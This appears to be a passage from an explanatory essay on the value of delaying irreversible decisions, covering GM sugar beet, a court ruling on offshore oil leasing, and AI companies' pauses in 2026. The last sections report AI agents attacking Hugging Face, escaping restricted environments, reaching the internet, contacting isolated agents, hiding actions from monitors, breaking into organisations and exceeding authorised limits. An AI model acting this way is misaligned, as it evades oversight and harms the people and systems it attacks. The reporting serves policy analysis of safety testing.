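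A more serious objection is that the model deals with uncertainty about the wrong thing. Its hurdle reflects uncertainty about farm profits, and it treats the irreversible cost as a fixed amount. A government that followed the formula would wait to learn whether the beet was profitable, but the main public argument for waiting was to learn how the beet affected wildlife.

Some of that evidence came in 2003, when British researchers published the results of trials on working farms. They found fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies in fields of genetically modified beet than in fields of conventional beet. The following year the British government said it would oppose growing the beet in the way the trials had tested. These limited trials changed a decision, but the harm came from the weedkiller rather than from escaping genes, so farmers could probably have undone much of it by spraying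 differently.

American farmers quickly adopted genetically modified sugar beet after 2008. In 2010 a court cancelled its approval because the government hadn't studied the environmental effects properly. By then it made up about 95 per cent of the country's sugar beet, and early the next year the government let farmers plant it again while the study continued. Within three seasons, the crop had become hard to withdraw for commercial reasons, regardless of whether its genes had spread in the wild.

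### The value of waiting in court

The Interior Department's offshore programme for 2012 to 2017 allowed 15 lease sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, challenged the programme in court, arguing in part that the department should have calculated the value of the information it would gain by delaying the sales. Advocates had already petitioned the department to include option value. According to The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*, an account by one of those advocates, the department refused but claimed to be studying the idea for later programmes.

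The D.C. Circuit accepted the economic argument. It compared the right to lease later with a financial option and wrote that delay has a "tangible present economic benefit", because drilling may become safer and cheaper and people may learn more about the damage fossil fuels do. (Safer drilling is a safeguard rather than information.) The court also recognised that every day of waiting has a cost.

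Waiting can cause environmental damage. The department argued that if it left the oil under the sea, Americans would import more by tanker and extract more gas on land, closer to where people live. The court found this reasonable. A planner comparing drilling with waiting should therefore count the pollution during the wait.

The court nevertheless ruled for the department in March 2015. It found that the department did not have to price this information because no method for doing so was well enough established. The department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and then estimate harms that nobody yet knew about. The court cited Livermore (2013) on how much data this would take, although Michael Livermore had argued the case for the environmental group.

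The department had considered the value of waiting without putting a number on it, and that was enough. It had discussed delaying sales until it knew more about responding to oil spills, and had scheduled the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, late in the programme to allow time to gather more information.

The judges called their decision narrow. An agency can't ignore a well-established method just because it prefers not to use it, and the court suggested that it might have ruled differently "had the path been well worn". This gives agencies an incentive not to estimate option value, because trying to do so would help establish the method. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to a later leasing programme, and wrote that the law requires reasoned decisions but not "analytical perfection".

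The delay in the Arctic proved useful. In September 2015, with oil prices low, Shell abandoned its search for oil in the Chukchi Sea after a disappointing well. The next month the department cancelled both Arctic lease sales, citing market conditions and weak interest from companies. The news was about profits rather than environmental harm, but it changed the decision because the department hadn't yet sold the leases. The department benefited from waiting without having to calculate an exact option value.

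### AI companies' pauses in 2026

No speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's applied to the leading AI companies in 2026, but some slowed down voluntarily. As with the pause proposed in 2023, how much they could learn from slowing down depended on whether they had a specific question to answer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety.

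On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The classification therefore changed the terms of the release without preventing it. OpenAI could have tested Astra without pausing other training. The measures it announced in August were mostly about security, monitoring and alignment research, so the pause probably did more to give OpenAI time for safeguards than to produce information.

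The September pause produced much more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

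OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression program that much of the web uses, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

OpenAI learned more about its defences in these 11 days than it would have by only waiting, because it ran a test. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to its value.

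It is harder to tell whether the findings affected the decision to resume training. They changed how OpenAI trains its models, and the company had said it would restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). But OpenAI judged its own confidence, and outsiders can't tell from that condition what result would have kept training stopped.

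Outside checks were incomplete too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

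Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, it stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It was useful to find out whether other tests had the same fault. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which suggests that checking was worthwhile but doesn't show that the pause led to the discovery. Stopping the tests also deprived the company of information, since they were one of the ways it learned how dangerous its models were.

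The clearest case of news changing a decision involved no pause in training. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The tests addressed a definite question, and OpenAI got the bad news while it could still act on it.

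OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, which helped. If customers had already built products on the model, OpenAI would have had to weigh their complaints against a risk that most of them hadn't seen. It can still release the model if it fixes the problem, but until then it loses what the model would have earned. Its decision doesn't bind other companies, and a competitor whose model has the same fault may not test for it.
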